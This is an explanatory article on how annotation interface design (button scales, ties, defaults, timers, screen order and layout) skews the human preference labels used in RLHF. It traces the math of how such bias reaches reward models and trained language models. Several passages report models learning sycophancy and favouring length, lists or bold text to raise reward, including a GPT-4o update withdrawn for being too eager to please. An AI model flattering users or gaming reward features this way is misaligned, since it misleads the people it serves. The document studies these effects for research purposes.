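# How annotation interface design shapes the human feedback used to align models

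## How human feedback is collected and what the interface decides

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. Developers then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Some of the data for this later training comes from annotators, people who label, compare, correct or write text that developers use to train or evaluate a model. Annotators include paid contractors who compare answers, volunteers, specialists who write example answers, and ordinary users who click a thumbs-up.

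An annotation interface is everything between the annotator and the recorded label, including the screens, questions, answer options, defaults, suggestions and timer. Its designer decides what annotators read first and which answers they can give. Two designs can therefore produce different labels from the same pool of people on the same items. A systematic difference of this kind is an interface effect, and in the dataset it looks like a real preference.

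### Preference labels, demonstrations and oversight signals

A preference label records that a person judged one response better than another. A supervised fine-tuning (SFT) demonstration is an example answer that a person writes or edits and a model learns to imitate. An oversight signal is a human verdict on a model's work, such as an approval, a correction or a flag.

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained on demonstrations and then on preference labels. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations for the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several model answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They fitted it with the Bradley-Terry formula,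 which turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. Finally, the language model generated answers to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The demonstrations covered about 13,000 training prompts, the rankings 33,000 and the last step 31,000. No one labelled anything in the last step, so if the reward model had learned some effect of the ranking screen's design, no one was checking each answer for it.

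Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are much easier to give than demonstrations, and that the person giving them need not be good at the task. Besides comparisons, they list yes-or-no critiques, numerical scores, corrections, comments in ordinary language and implicit feedback.

Several of these types of feedback are oversight signals, as when a programmer rejects a change proposed by an AI coding agent or a chatbot user clicks thumbs-down. These signals may only stop a piece of work, but they can also be used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

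People no longer supply all of this feedback. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judges that models now write most demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic work finds that preference labels from models do about as well as human labels, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, while people still create the tests and reference answers.

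### One comparison, from prompt to recorded label

Anthropic's early chat interface is documented in enough detail to trace a single label from start to finish. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and on the freelancing site Upwork.

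A worker typed a message, such as a request for advice. The screen then showed two responses, A and B, which could be from the same model or two different ones. A row of buttons under them ranged from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. According to Lambert, there were eight buttons, and none for a tie. The worker clicked a button, the conversation continued from the preferred response, and the worker wrote the next message. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons.

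The researchers discarded every comparison in which the worker had chosen the weakest grade of preference, and they treated all the others as binary and of equal weight. The eight buttons therefore produced only three outcomes: A, B, or no record. The longer instructions told workers to click towards the middle when two responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems. Clicking a middle button discarded the comparison, but workers were told only that this would avoid teaching the AI bad behaviour.

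Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, found that preference data came from rankings of groups of responses, scores combined with rankings, and choices between two responses. Developers often reduce all of these to pairs of a chosen and a rejected response.

In one version of the task in the Anthropic interface, workers picked the more helpful response, and in another, meant to expose bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. The conversation always continued from the chosen response, so helpful conversations tended to improve and harmful ones to get worse. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let users pick mainly the better response. They reached this view after the fact and did not test it by collecting the same data both ways.

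The other choice came later, when the researchers let Upwork workers edit a response. If a worker did so, the researchers assumed the edit was better and stored a comparison of the edited text with the original, in place of the worker's choice between A and B. This affected less than a tenth of the data from that phase, but in those cases the recorded preference was the designers' inference rather than a judgement the worker had entered.

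### The choices an interface makes

OpenAI's labelling tool for InstructGPT spread the work over several pages. Screenshots from Ouyang and colleagues show that contractors saw the instruction next to a single output, rated that output from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained violent content, or gave harmful advice. They reached the page for ranking all the outputs only after doing this for each one. Either the ratings they had already given or the minutes they had spent thinking about harm could plausibly influence the ranking.

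The number of items on the ranking page also affects how many comparisons one mistake can spoil. Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. Putting one of nine outputs in the wrong place can spoil as many as eight pairs. The researchers found that pairs from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled them together as separate data points, so they kept each prompt's pairs together in training.

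Two responses can appear side by side or one after the other, and the annotator may not see both in full. ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two answers to one message. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, an undated post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the text above them: "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT. Which response do you prefer?" *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* describes boxes so narrow that they cut off the edges of long answers. According to *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*, the whole answer box was clickable, so a programmer who tried to select code to test it cast a vote instead. These are single complaints and don't establish how common the problems were, but they show how a click meant for something else can end up in a dataset as a preference.

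The wording of a question can change which of two responses an annotator should choose, because the more helpful response isn't always the more truthful one. OpenAI's instructions told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A polished answer containing an invented fact could therefore be preferred under the training instructions but not under the evaluation instructions.

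**Scales and ties.** Annotators often find two responses about equally good, and interfaces differ considerably in what they let annotators record when this happens. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models side by side, with one button for a tie and another for "both are bad". In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) gave annotators a slider from 1 to 8 with no midpoint. In *Stupid Feature*, another ChatGPT user objects to having to pick a winner from two wrong answers.

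| Interface | What an undecided annotator does | What the click says |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chat comparison (Bai and colleagues) | Clicks one of the two middle buttons | A weak preference, which the researchers discard |
| InstructGPT's ranking page (Ouyang and colleagues) | Gives both outputs the same rank, as the designers encouraged | A tie |
| Slider from 1 to 8 (Lambert) | Picks 4 or 5 | A slight preference for A or for B |
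| *Chatbot Arena* | Clicks "tie" or "both are bad" | A tie, or a rejection of both |
| ChatGPT's two-answer prompt (*Stupid Feature*) | Picks one anyway | A preference |

The Anthropic scale and the 1-to-8 slider look nearly identical to annotators. But a developer who reduces the slider's answers to chosen and rejected without first dropping the 4s and 5s, which represent ties, records every tie as a preference for one response. An annotator who habitually clicks 4 then appears to prefer whichever response was A.

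**Defaults, suggestions and drafts.** A default is the answer recorded if the annotator does nothing. A suggested label is an answer that a model proposes to the annotator. A pre-filled label is a suggestion already selected in the form, so the annotator has to act only to change it. In writing tasks, the equivalent is a model's draft, which the annotator edits instead of writing from scratch.

Smaller interface choices also shape demonstrations. Volunteers for *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), an open dataset of chats, wrote their answers above a progress bar that the designers had added to encourage longer messages. On an early writing screen at OpenAI, contractors wrote one general instruction with several worked examples, and researchers made multiple training items from each set. Ouyang and colleagues give this as the reason their demonstration set has 11,295 training prompts from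 contractors and only 1,430 from customers.

**Timers and pace.** InstructGPT's labelling page displayed a running clock next to the "Submit" and "Skip" buttons. Even without a deadline, a clock reminds people that they are taking a while. Pay can also encourage speed. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers per task, which Bai and colleagues say encouraged quicker conversations. These workers produced 80 to 85 per cent of the comparisons made by regular workers in a typical week.

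### Current practice

The two detailed examples above date from 2022 because little as detailed has been published since. As of September 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and their methods for collecting it. He says that laboratories and data vendors agree on long written instructions, and that the labels arrive in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract. Outsiders normally don't see the instructions or the annotation screens.

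The publicly visible part of current practice is the feedback collected inside products. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that before a launch it tests candidate models on a small share of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Google occasionally shows two responses in AI Studio, its tool for developers, and asks which one the user prefers. Lambert notes that companies differ in whether they use such votes to train the next model or only to help evaluate it.

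A thumbs rating also gives the company more than the one bit the user enters. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users to examine how the thumbs buttons shape what people can contribute to the model's development.

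Lambert calls the interface "more of an art than a science" because researchers have not studied well how subtle changes in it affect the way people interact with a model. For example, users may think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) made a similar complaint three years earlier in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, after finding little to no discussion of interface design in RLHF for summarisation. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the book, lists the annotator's interface among the things a reward model compresses into its single score, along with helpfulness, tone and length.

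### Satisficing, anchoring and automation bias

Survey researchers and psychologists were studying how people fill in forms and read instruments long before anyone trained chatbots, and three of their concepts recur in work on annotation.

Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough to move on instead of working out the best one. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word, and Jon Krosnick brought it into survey research, arguing that people satisfice more when a question is hard and they have little motivation. A familiar example is ticking the same column for every question on a page.

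Anchoring occurs when a value or answer people see first pulls their later judgement towards it. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 experiment, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of checking for oneself. In the standard example, pilots in flight simulators shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though their other instruments showed no sign of a fire. The bias also leads operators to overlook faults when the system raises no alarm.

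Satisficing, anchoring and trust in the model are easy to confuse in annotation data. An annotator who leaves a wrong pre-filled label unchanged may have wanted to finish, may have started from the suggestion and adjusted too little, or may have trusted the model. The recorded label is the same in each case, but the remedies probably differ. Better pay or more time should reduce satisficing. It is less clear that they would reduce anchoring, which occurred in the wheel experiment even though nobody had reason to trust the wheel.

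### Interface effects, random error and real disagreement

Labels can vary for reasons unrelated to the interface. An annotator may make a random error, such as misreading a sentence or hitting the wrong button, and would answer differently on a second try. Two annotators may also have a real disagreement because one prefers a short answer and the other a warm one, and both would give the same verdicts a week later. Lambert lists as an open question whether developers should treat such disagreement as noise or as a signal.

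An interface effect moves many people's labels in the same direction, so adding annotators does not remove it. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the screen layout leads each annotator, independently, to pick the left one 60 per cent of the time. With three annotators, the majority favours the left response about 65 per cent of the time, and with 25 it does so about 85 per cent of the time, so more votes make the wrong conclusion look firmer. The statistical methods that Gooding and colleagues review, which treat annotators as a source of noise and estimate the truth behind their labels, have the same problem whenever annotators share a mistake.

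Random error, disagreement between people, and interface effects each require a different comparison to detect. When the same person labels the same item twice on the same screen, differences between the two labels give an estimate of random error. If the labels of different people using the same screen vary more than that error explains, the extra variation suggests disagreement. To detect an interface effect, a researcher has to give the same items to comparable people on different screens, preferably assigned at random.

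Agreement rates from a single interface cannot show how its design affects feedback. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 per cent of the time. The ten-point gap cannot be attributed to the interfaces alone, because the prompts, instructions, selection of workers and groups being compared also differed. Nor does high agreement show that labels are correct, since annotators who all accept the same pre-filled label will agree perfectly even if it is wrong.

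## How a bias in the labels reaches the trained model

The pairs of chosen and rejected responses used to train a reward model usually come with no record of the interface the annotators saw. If the interface influenced their choices, it also affects the fitted scores, and we can use the Bradley-Terry formula to work out how.

### The formula and the loss

With r for the score of a response, the formula is:

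P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A response that is 1 point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that is 3 points ahead wins 95 per cent. Inverting the formula converts a win rate p into a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of p.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, which for each comparison is:

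loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response already scored 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scored 1 point lower. Over many comparisons of the same two responses, the average loss is lowest when their score gap equals the log-odds of the rate at which annotators chose one over the other. That rate includes any effect the interface had on their choices.

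To see what happens to the interface's contribution, add a term t to the formula:

P(annotator chooses A) = σ(q(A) − q(B) + t)

Here q is the quality annotators would see in a response if the interface did not influence them. The effect of t on the fitted scores depends on whether t is random, varies with the response's position on the screen, or varies with something in the response itself.

### Random flips

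Suppose first that the interface has no consistent direction and simply causes slips, as when a button is too close to its neighbour. If a fraction ε of choices come out reversed, a true winning rate p is recorded as:

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

With 10 per cent of choices reversed, a response that should win 73 per cent of the time wins 68.5 per cent, and its lead in fitted score falls from 1 to 0.78. Larger leads shrink by a larger proportion. But the better response keeps the higher score as long as ε, the fraction of choices reversed, is below one half. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) derives the same factor, 1 − 2ε, for the average update in a related training method, and notes that each label stays as variable as before. Offsetting the weaker signal therefore takes more labels, about 1.6 times as many when 10 per cent are reversed.

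Experiments generally show that reward learning tolerates random errors in the labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 per cent of 300,000 simulated labels differed from the noiseless choice, and performance still improved with model size in the predicted way. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25 per cent random label noise scored 80 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test on which guessing scores about 50 per cent.

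The most detailed simulation is in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Wu had also found that people rarely notice when someone swaps their recorded choice. For the simulation, he randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. He then trained two reward models on each version, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

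The average score margin between chosen and rejected responses halved at 16.3 per cent corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6 per cent for Gemma. The formula gives a halving point of 25 per cent for nearly equal responses and about 19 per cent for pairs in which the better response wins nine times in ten. DeBERTa's result is fairly close to the lower figure, but Gemma's is higher than the formula predicts. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The swaps also added to errors already in HH-RLHF, which Wu puts at 10 to 15 per cent.

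Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10 per cent corruption and by 4.5 at 30 per cent. It depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap, so a large loss of margin can leave it almost unchanged. Yet even at 10 per cent corruption, the DeBERTa model ranked the two responses differently from its clean counterpart in 11 per cent of test pairs.

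Wu also tested whether the damage carried over to choosing responses. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts, had each corrupted reward model pick one, and scored the picks with the clean reward model. Selection with the clean model raised that score by 0.335. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, the gain was effectively zero, but the corrupted model's own scores still rose steadily with N, so a developer watching only those scores would think selection was working.

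The reference scorer was a model trained on HH-RLHF, so these results measure departure from the clean model's preferences. No person judged whether the selected responses were worse. The swaps were also artificial, and real interface effects are unlikely to affect all pairs equally. Wu tested uneven swaps by reversing 30 per cent of the labels in two ways. Reversing the pairs with the largest score margins left most of the signal intact, and DeBERTa's preferences differed from the clean model's on 23 per cent of test pairs. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins raised that figure to 40 per cent and nearly destroyed the signal in both models.

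An interface has the most influence on close pairs, where a small push is enough to change the choice. Swapping labels uniformly at random may therefore make reward models look more robust than they are. However, Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas an interface would normally reverse only some.

### A preference for the first response

Position bias has a direction, so the term t is +b when A comes first and −b when it comes second. In Chi, Chen and colleagues' *Copilot Arena* (2025), programmers voting on code suggestions picked the first one 86 per cent of the time. If annotators choose between two equally good responses at the same rate, b is the log-odds of 0.86, or about 1.8.

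A response that is truly 1 point better than its rival would win 73 per cent of the time without position bias.

| Where the better response appears | Log-odds of choosing it | How often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 | 94% |
| Second | 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 | 31% |
| Each place half the time | — | 62.5% |

If the better response always comes second, it loses more than two-thirds of comparisons. Randomising the order makes the better response win more often than it loses, and splits the votes evenly between two equally good responses.

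However, averaging the two orders doesn't recover the strength of the preference. A winning rate of 62.5 per cent corresponds to a score gap of 0.51, about half the true gap of 1. Annotators are already nearly certain to choose the first response because of its position, so the difference in quality changes few of their choices. An analyst would need three to four times as many votes as without the position bias to establish which response was better with the same confidence.

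*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) derives the size of this loss. Let D be the rate at which annotators choose the first of two equally good responses, minus the rate at which they choose the second. When each response is equally likely to appear first and the two are nearly equal in quality, the fitted gap is about 1 − D² times the true gap. In the example, D is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, so the factor is 0.48, close to the 0.51 found at a true gap of 1.

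Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on language models acting as judges, to which the same formula applies. Across 15 judges, measured and predicted shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity to quality was 0.36 when the analysis ignored position and 0.67 when the analysis accounted for it. The test shows that a judge can appear poor at telling good responses from bad ones mainly because it favours one side. It doesn't show that human annotators have one stable position effect each.

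Position bias could do more harm when it varies from prompt to prompt. If it shrank every score gap equally, the responses would keep their order and a developer could rescale the scores. But suppose annotators rely more on position when answers are long and technical. Real differences between technical answers will then look smaller than equally large differences between simple ones, and the reward model will learn weaker preferences on the prompts that are hard to judge.

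An analyst who knows which response came first can undo the shrinkage and recover the true gap. In the example, the better response wins 94 per cent of the time when shown first and 31 per cent when shown second, which correspond to log-odds of 2.8 and −0.8. Their average is 1, the true gap, and half the distance between them is 1.8, the position term. The analyst has to average the log-odds, because averaging the winning rates first produced the shrunken gap of 0.51.

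When there are many responses and unequal numbers of votes, the analyst fits all the scores and b together. *LLMAdBench* (2026) applies Davidson and Beaver's 1977 version of this method to human judgements of adverts inside chatbot answers, with an added term for ties.

Estimating the position term requires a record of the display order, which datasets of chosen and rejected responses often lack. Liu and colleagues point out that relabelling the preferred response as A erases this information. The order also has to vary. If one model's responses always came first, a high score for that model and a large position term would explain the votes equally well. According to *DIAL* (2026), the comparison design determines whether the position effect can be separated from quality.

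Randomising the order in part of the data can help correct the rest. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers rated AI output on job tasks, used ratings collected in random order to help estimate a correction for earlier ratings whose order was fixed. This assumes the position effect carries over from one batch to the other. Copilot Arena randomised the order and logged it, but Chi and colleagues fitted their leaderboard without a position term. By the arithmetic above, the leaderboard should still show which of two models is better but understate the gap between them.

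### Features that travel with the response

The interface can also make annotators favour something in the response, such as its length. A tight deadline might lead them to treat a long answer as a thorough one. A box that cuts off the end of long answers might do the opposite. Let f be the length of a response and w the weight that the interface adds to it. The term is now t = w × (f(A) − f(B)), and the formula becomes:

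P(annotator chooses A) = σ([q(A) + w × f(A)] − [q(B) + w × f(B)])

This is the original Bradley-Terry formula, with q + w × f in place of r. A reward model that scores each response as q + w × f fits the label probabilities exactly, and the only other scores that fit as well differ from these by the same constant for every response. Collecting more labels brings the estimate closer to this biased reward. Randomizing which side of the screen each response appears on doesn't remove a length bias, because a response has the same length on either side.

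Suppose two answers are equally good and the length term is worth 0.5. The longer one wins 62 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as in the position example, where one response was better. The two cases look the same in a table that records only the chosen and rejected responses, without the display order. Held-out accuracy won't reveal the problem if the test labels come from the same interface, because a reward model that has learned to favour length will predict those labels better.

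Reward models can learn to favour length even when annotators don't care about it. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can learn to favour an irrelevant feature under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The feature may be more common in winning responses, or it may be correlated with features that do matter. Both are properties of the population the pairs come from, so adding more pairs from that population doesn't remove them. This result holds for a simplified class of models whose preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features. Large language models are more complicated, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that their sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they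 are wrong, grew with the number of DPO training pairs. Removing over 70 per cent of the dataset left sycophancy unchanged.

Sometimes the labels come from several interfaces and nobody records which one produced each label. The interface is then an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by how often each beats the others on average, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

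Scoring responses by the votes they win ignores how strongly annotators prefer one to another. For example, 60 per cent of labels might come from a phone layout that hides the last paragraph, where response A looks slightly better than B. The other 40 per cent might come from a full-page layout, where the last paragraph shows that A is dangerously wrong. If annotators always choose the response that looks better to them, A wins 60 per cent of the votes and gets the higher score.

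Formatting, such as lists and bold text, is the best-documented example of a feature that becomes part of the reward. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined 49,865 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Lists appeared in 38.8 per cent of the preferred responses and 31.7 per cent of the others, and bold text appeared in 7.6 and 4.5 per cent respectively. The preferred responses were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160. These figures don't show that people voted for the formatting, because better answers may use more of it.

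To isolate the effect on the reward model, the researchers started with 71,600 preference pairs, removed those containing the format under study, and added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred response had the format. They then tested the reward model on pairs of responses that were identical except for that format. Without the added data, the version with a list scored higher 51 per cent of the time. Adding pairs equal to 0.14 per cent of the dataset, or about 100, raised this to 71.5 per cent, and adding 0.7 per cent raised it to 77.5 per cent. For bold text, adding 0.7 per cent raised the figure from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

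The 500 added pairs had this effect, even though Wu's reward models withstood thousands of swapped labels, because they all biased the model in the same direction, while the effects of random swaps largely cancel out. The added pairs were also almost the only evidence about lists in the dataset, since the researchers had removed the rest. In a dataset full of lists, 500 such pairs would probably matter much less. The effect depends on the biased pairs' share of all pairs that differ in the feature. For a rare feature, that share can be large even when the biased labels are a tiny part of the whole dataset.

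Deleting formatted responses reduced the bias, but it also removed 57 per cent of the pairs from an ordinary version of the dataset and lowered the reward model's scores on other tests. Zhang and colleagues did better by training separate scores for quality and format, which cut the win rate of bold text from 89 to 50.5 per cent and that of lists from 92.5 to 53 per cent, with little loss elsewhere. But this method requires the developer to know which feature to look for.

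Reward models can also rely on such features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the features it studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences. The direction of length bias can also vary between models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to school mathematics questions, while some of the newest ones penalised them.

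### What optimisation adds

When developers train the language model against the reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If this training reaches its ideal end point, the probability of each response is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and λ is the strength of the penalty. Because λ is usually small, a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in behaviour.

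Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect of annotators' judgement shifting under stress, and the same arithmetic applies to a shift caused by the interface. If a fifth of the labels come from annotators who favour a certain kind of response by an extra 15 percentage points, that kind of response wins 53 per cent of comparisons instead of 50, which adds 0.12 to its reward. With λ at 0.1, a common setting, the odds of the model producing it rise by a factor of e^1.2, or 3.3. A model that previously produced two responses equally often would then produce the favoured one 77 per cent of the time. The inputs are illustrative, and no one has measured them in a real annotation workforce.

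Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when optimisation increases or reduces a behaviour. For each prompt, they divide the starting model's possible responses into those that endorse the user's false belief and those that correct it. Sycophancy rises if the endorsing responses have the higher average of e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and a larger λ means weaker optimisation, and falls if the correcting responses do. Under weak optimisation, the group with the higher average reward also has the higher average of e^(r/λ). The size of the change also depends on the starting model, because optimisation has little to amplify if that model almost never endorses the false belief.

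They then trace the reward gap back to the labels. They take every pairing of an agreeing response with a correcting one, convert the rate at which annotators prefer the agreeing one into log-odds, and average the results. If the average is positive, the learned reward favours agreement. The average can be negative even when most votes favour agreement, because a few pairs in which annotators overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many slight preferences the other way. The same argument would work for any feature that divides responses into two groups.

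The proof assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model flexible enough to take any values, and language-model training that reaches its exact optimum. Relating the result to the labels also requires that the Bradley-Terry formula, or a similar one, describes the annotators correctly, or at least that the bias is large compared with the formula's error. The proof covers only weak optimisation; under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high rewards can reverse the prediction.

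Shapira and colleagues tested the main prediction with public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. This supports the step from reward to behaviour, but it doesn't test the step from labels to reward, because the researchers used existing reward models and did not vary how the labels were collected.

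Zhang and colleagues come closer to tracing a bias from the labels to the trained model. They trained language models with reward models that they had biased toward bold text and lists by adding pairs to the training data, and both kinds of formatting became more common in the output. The effect was stronger when the language model kept generating new responses for the reward model to score than when it trained once on a fixed batch. Repeated generation produced about as much bias after 20,000 prompts as the fixed batch did after 60,000, and the bias kept growing. Adding a list is easier than improving an answer, and each round of training is another opportunity to raise the score that way. However, even the reward model without the added pairs made formatting more common, so those pairs explain only part of the increase.

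In Anthropic's early chat interface, the worker who wrote the message also judged the two replies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than having someone else judge the replies, because a worker who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that shares it. They have not tested this, but a developer could do so by having both the worker who wrote each message and an independent annotator judge the same pair of replies.

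## Experiments on screen layout and question order

The clearest evidence that layout changes labels comes from *Annotation Sensitivity*, in which Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked annotators whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. They presented these questions in five arrangements, using the same 3,000 tweets each time, then trained separate models on the labels from each arrangement.

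### Five arrangements of two questions

The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that finds participants for paid studies, and randomly assigned each person to one arrangement. Everyone read a tutorial with definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets for a fixed hourly wage. Three people judged each tweet in each arrangement. After dropping two people's corrupted data, the researchers had 44,900 judgements.

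| Arrangement | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Single screen: tick either label, both, or "neither" | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Alternating screens, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Alternating screens, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two passes: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two passes: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

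The single screen produced the fewest labels of each kind. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

The researchers deliberately chose tweets that were hard to agree on, and three earlier annotators had disagreed about nearly two-thirds of the sample. These percentages therefore don't describe Twitter as a whole, and a set of clearer tweets would probably have shown smaller differences.

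The largest gaps, of about 7 percentage points, are too big to be due to chance. The effect of swapping the two questions is less certain. On alternating screens, annotators marked 29.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 28.2 per cent when it came second. Kern and colleagues report a t value (the difference divided by its standard error) of 5.93, which would make this difference highly significant. The published percentages give a t value of only about 2, even when the calculation overstates the certainty by treating each annotator's labels as independent. The same calculation gives t values of about 10 for the largest gaps.

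The arrangements also led to different labels for individual tweets. The researchers took each tweet's majority label within each arrangement and compared these labels across arrangements using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For offensive language, alpha was 0.63 to 0.66 between the single screen and the other four arrangements, and 0.70 to 0.74 among those four. Agreement on hate speech was lower, at 0.48 to 0.60, and was lowest for the arrangement with offensive language in the first pass.

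Much of this disagreement would occur even if the layout stayed the same, since two groups of three people would still sometimes reach different majorities. Kern and colleagues don't report how often that happens, so we can't work out from the alphas how much disagreement the layouts caused. The single screen's lower agreement on offensive language is more informative about the effect of layout, because every arrangement had three annotators per tweet.

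### What the trained models learned

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model with about 110 million parameters, to predict each kind of label. They trained on 2,250 tweets, tested on the other 750, and averaged the results of ten training runs. They mainly measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. Random guessing therefore scores 50 per cent.

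On test labels pooled from all five arrangements, the model trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2 per cent for offensive language, while the others scored between 79.2 and 80.2. For hate speech, it came fourth with 69.0 per cent, in a range of 68.1 to 70.4. Kern and colleagues' claim that the single screen gave the best hate speech models is true only on their second measure, ROC-AUC, where the single-screen model scored 0.806 and the others 0.794 to 0.803. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen tweet with the label above a randomly chosen one without it.

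Across every combination of training and test arrangement, models showed no advantage on test labels from the arrangement they were trained on. The test labels' arrangement often affected scores more than the training labels' arrangement did. The offensive-language models, for example, scored below average on single-screen test labels.

One reason may be that a layout can make people more reluctant to mark any tweet, without changing which tweets they find worst. A model trained on those labels would still rank the tweets correctly for another layout. The effects may also have been too small to show up against the noise in 6,750 training judgements. Either way, a developer can't rely on a drop in accuracy between interfaces to detect an interface effect.

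The models' predictions did differ. For offensive language, the single-screen model's predictions agreed less with those of the other models (alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than the other models' predictions agreed with one another (0.86 to 0.90). For hate speech, the models' predictions agreed much better (0.75 to 0.84) than the majority labels had, so training seems to have averaged out some of the noise in the labels.

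*Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) presents the experiment as evidence that separate screens improve training data. Survey research gives a reason to expect this. People who are told to tick all that apply in a list often stop after one or two reasonable options, and eye-tracking studies show that they don't read the whole list. Separate yes-or-no questions make them consider each option, although some people tend to say "yes" whatever the question. The course slides *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) also call the single screen "not ideal" and point to a gain of 2 percentage points in balanced accuracy from changing the layout.

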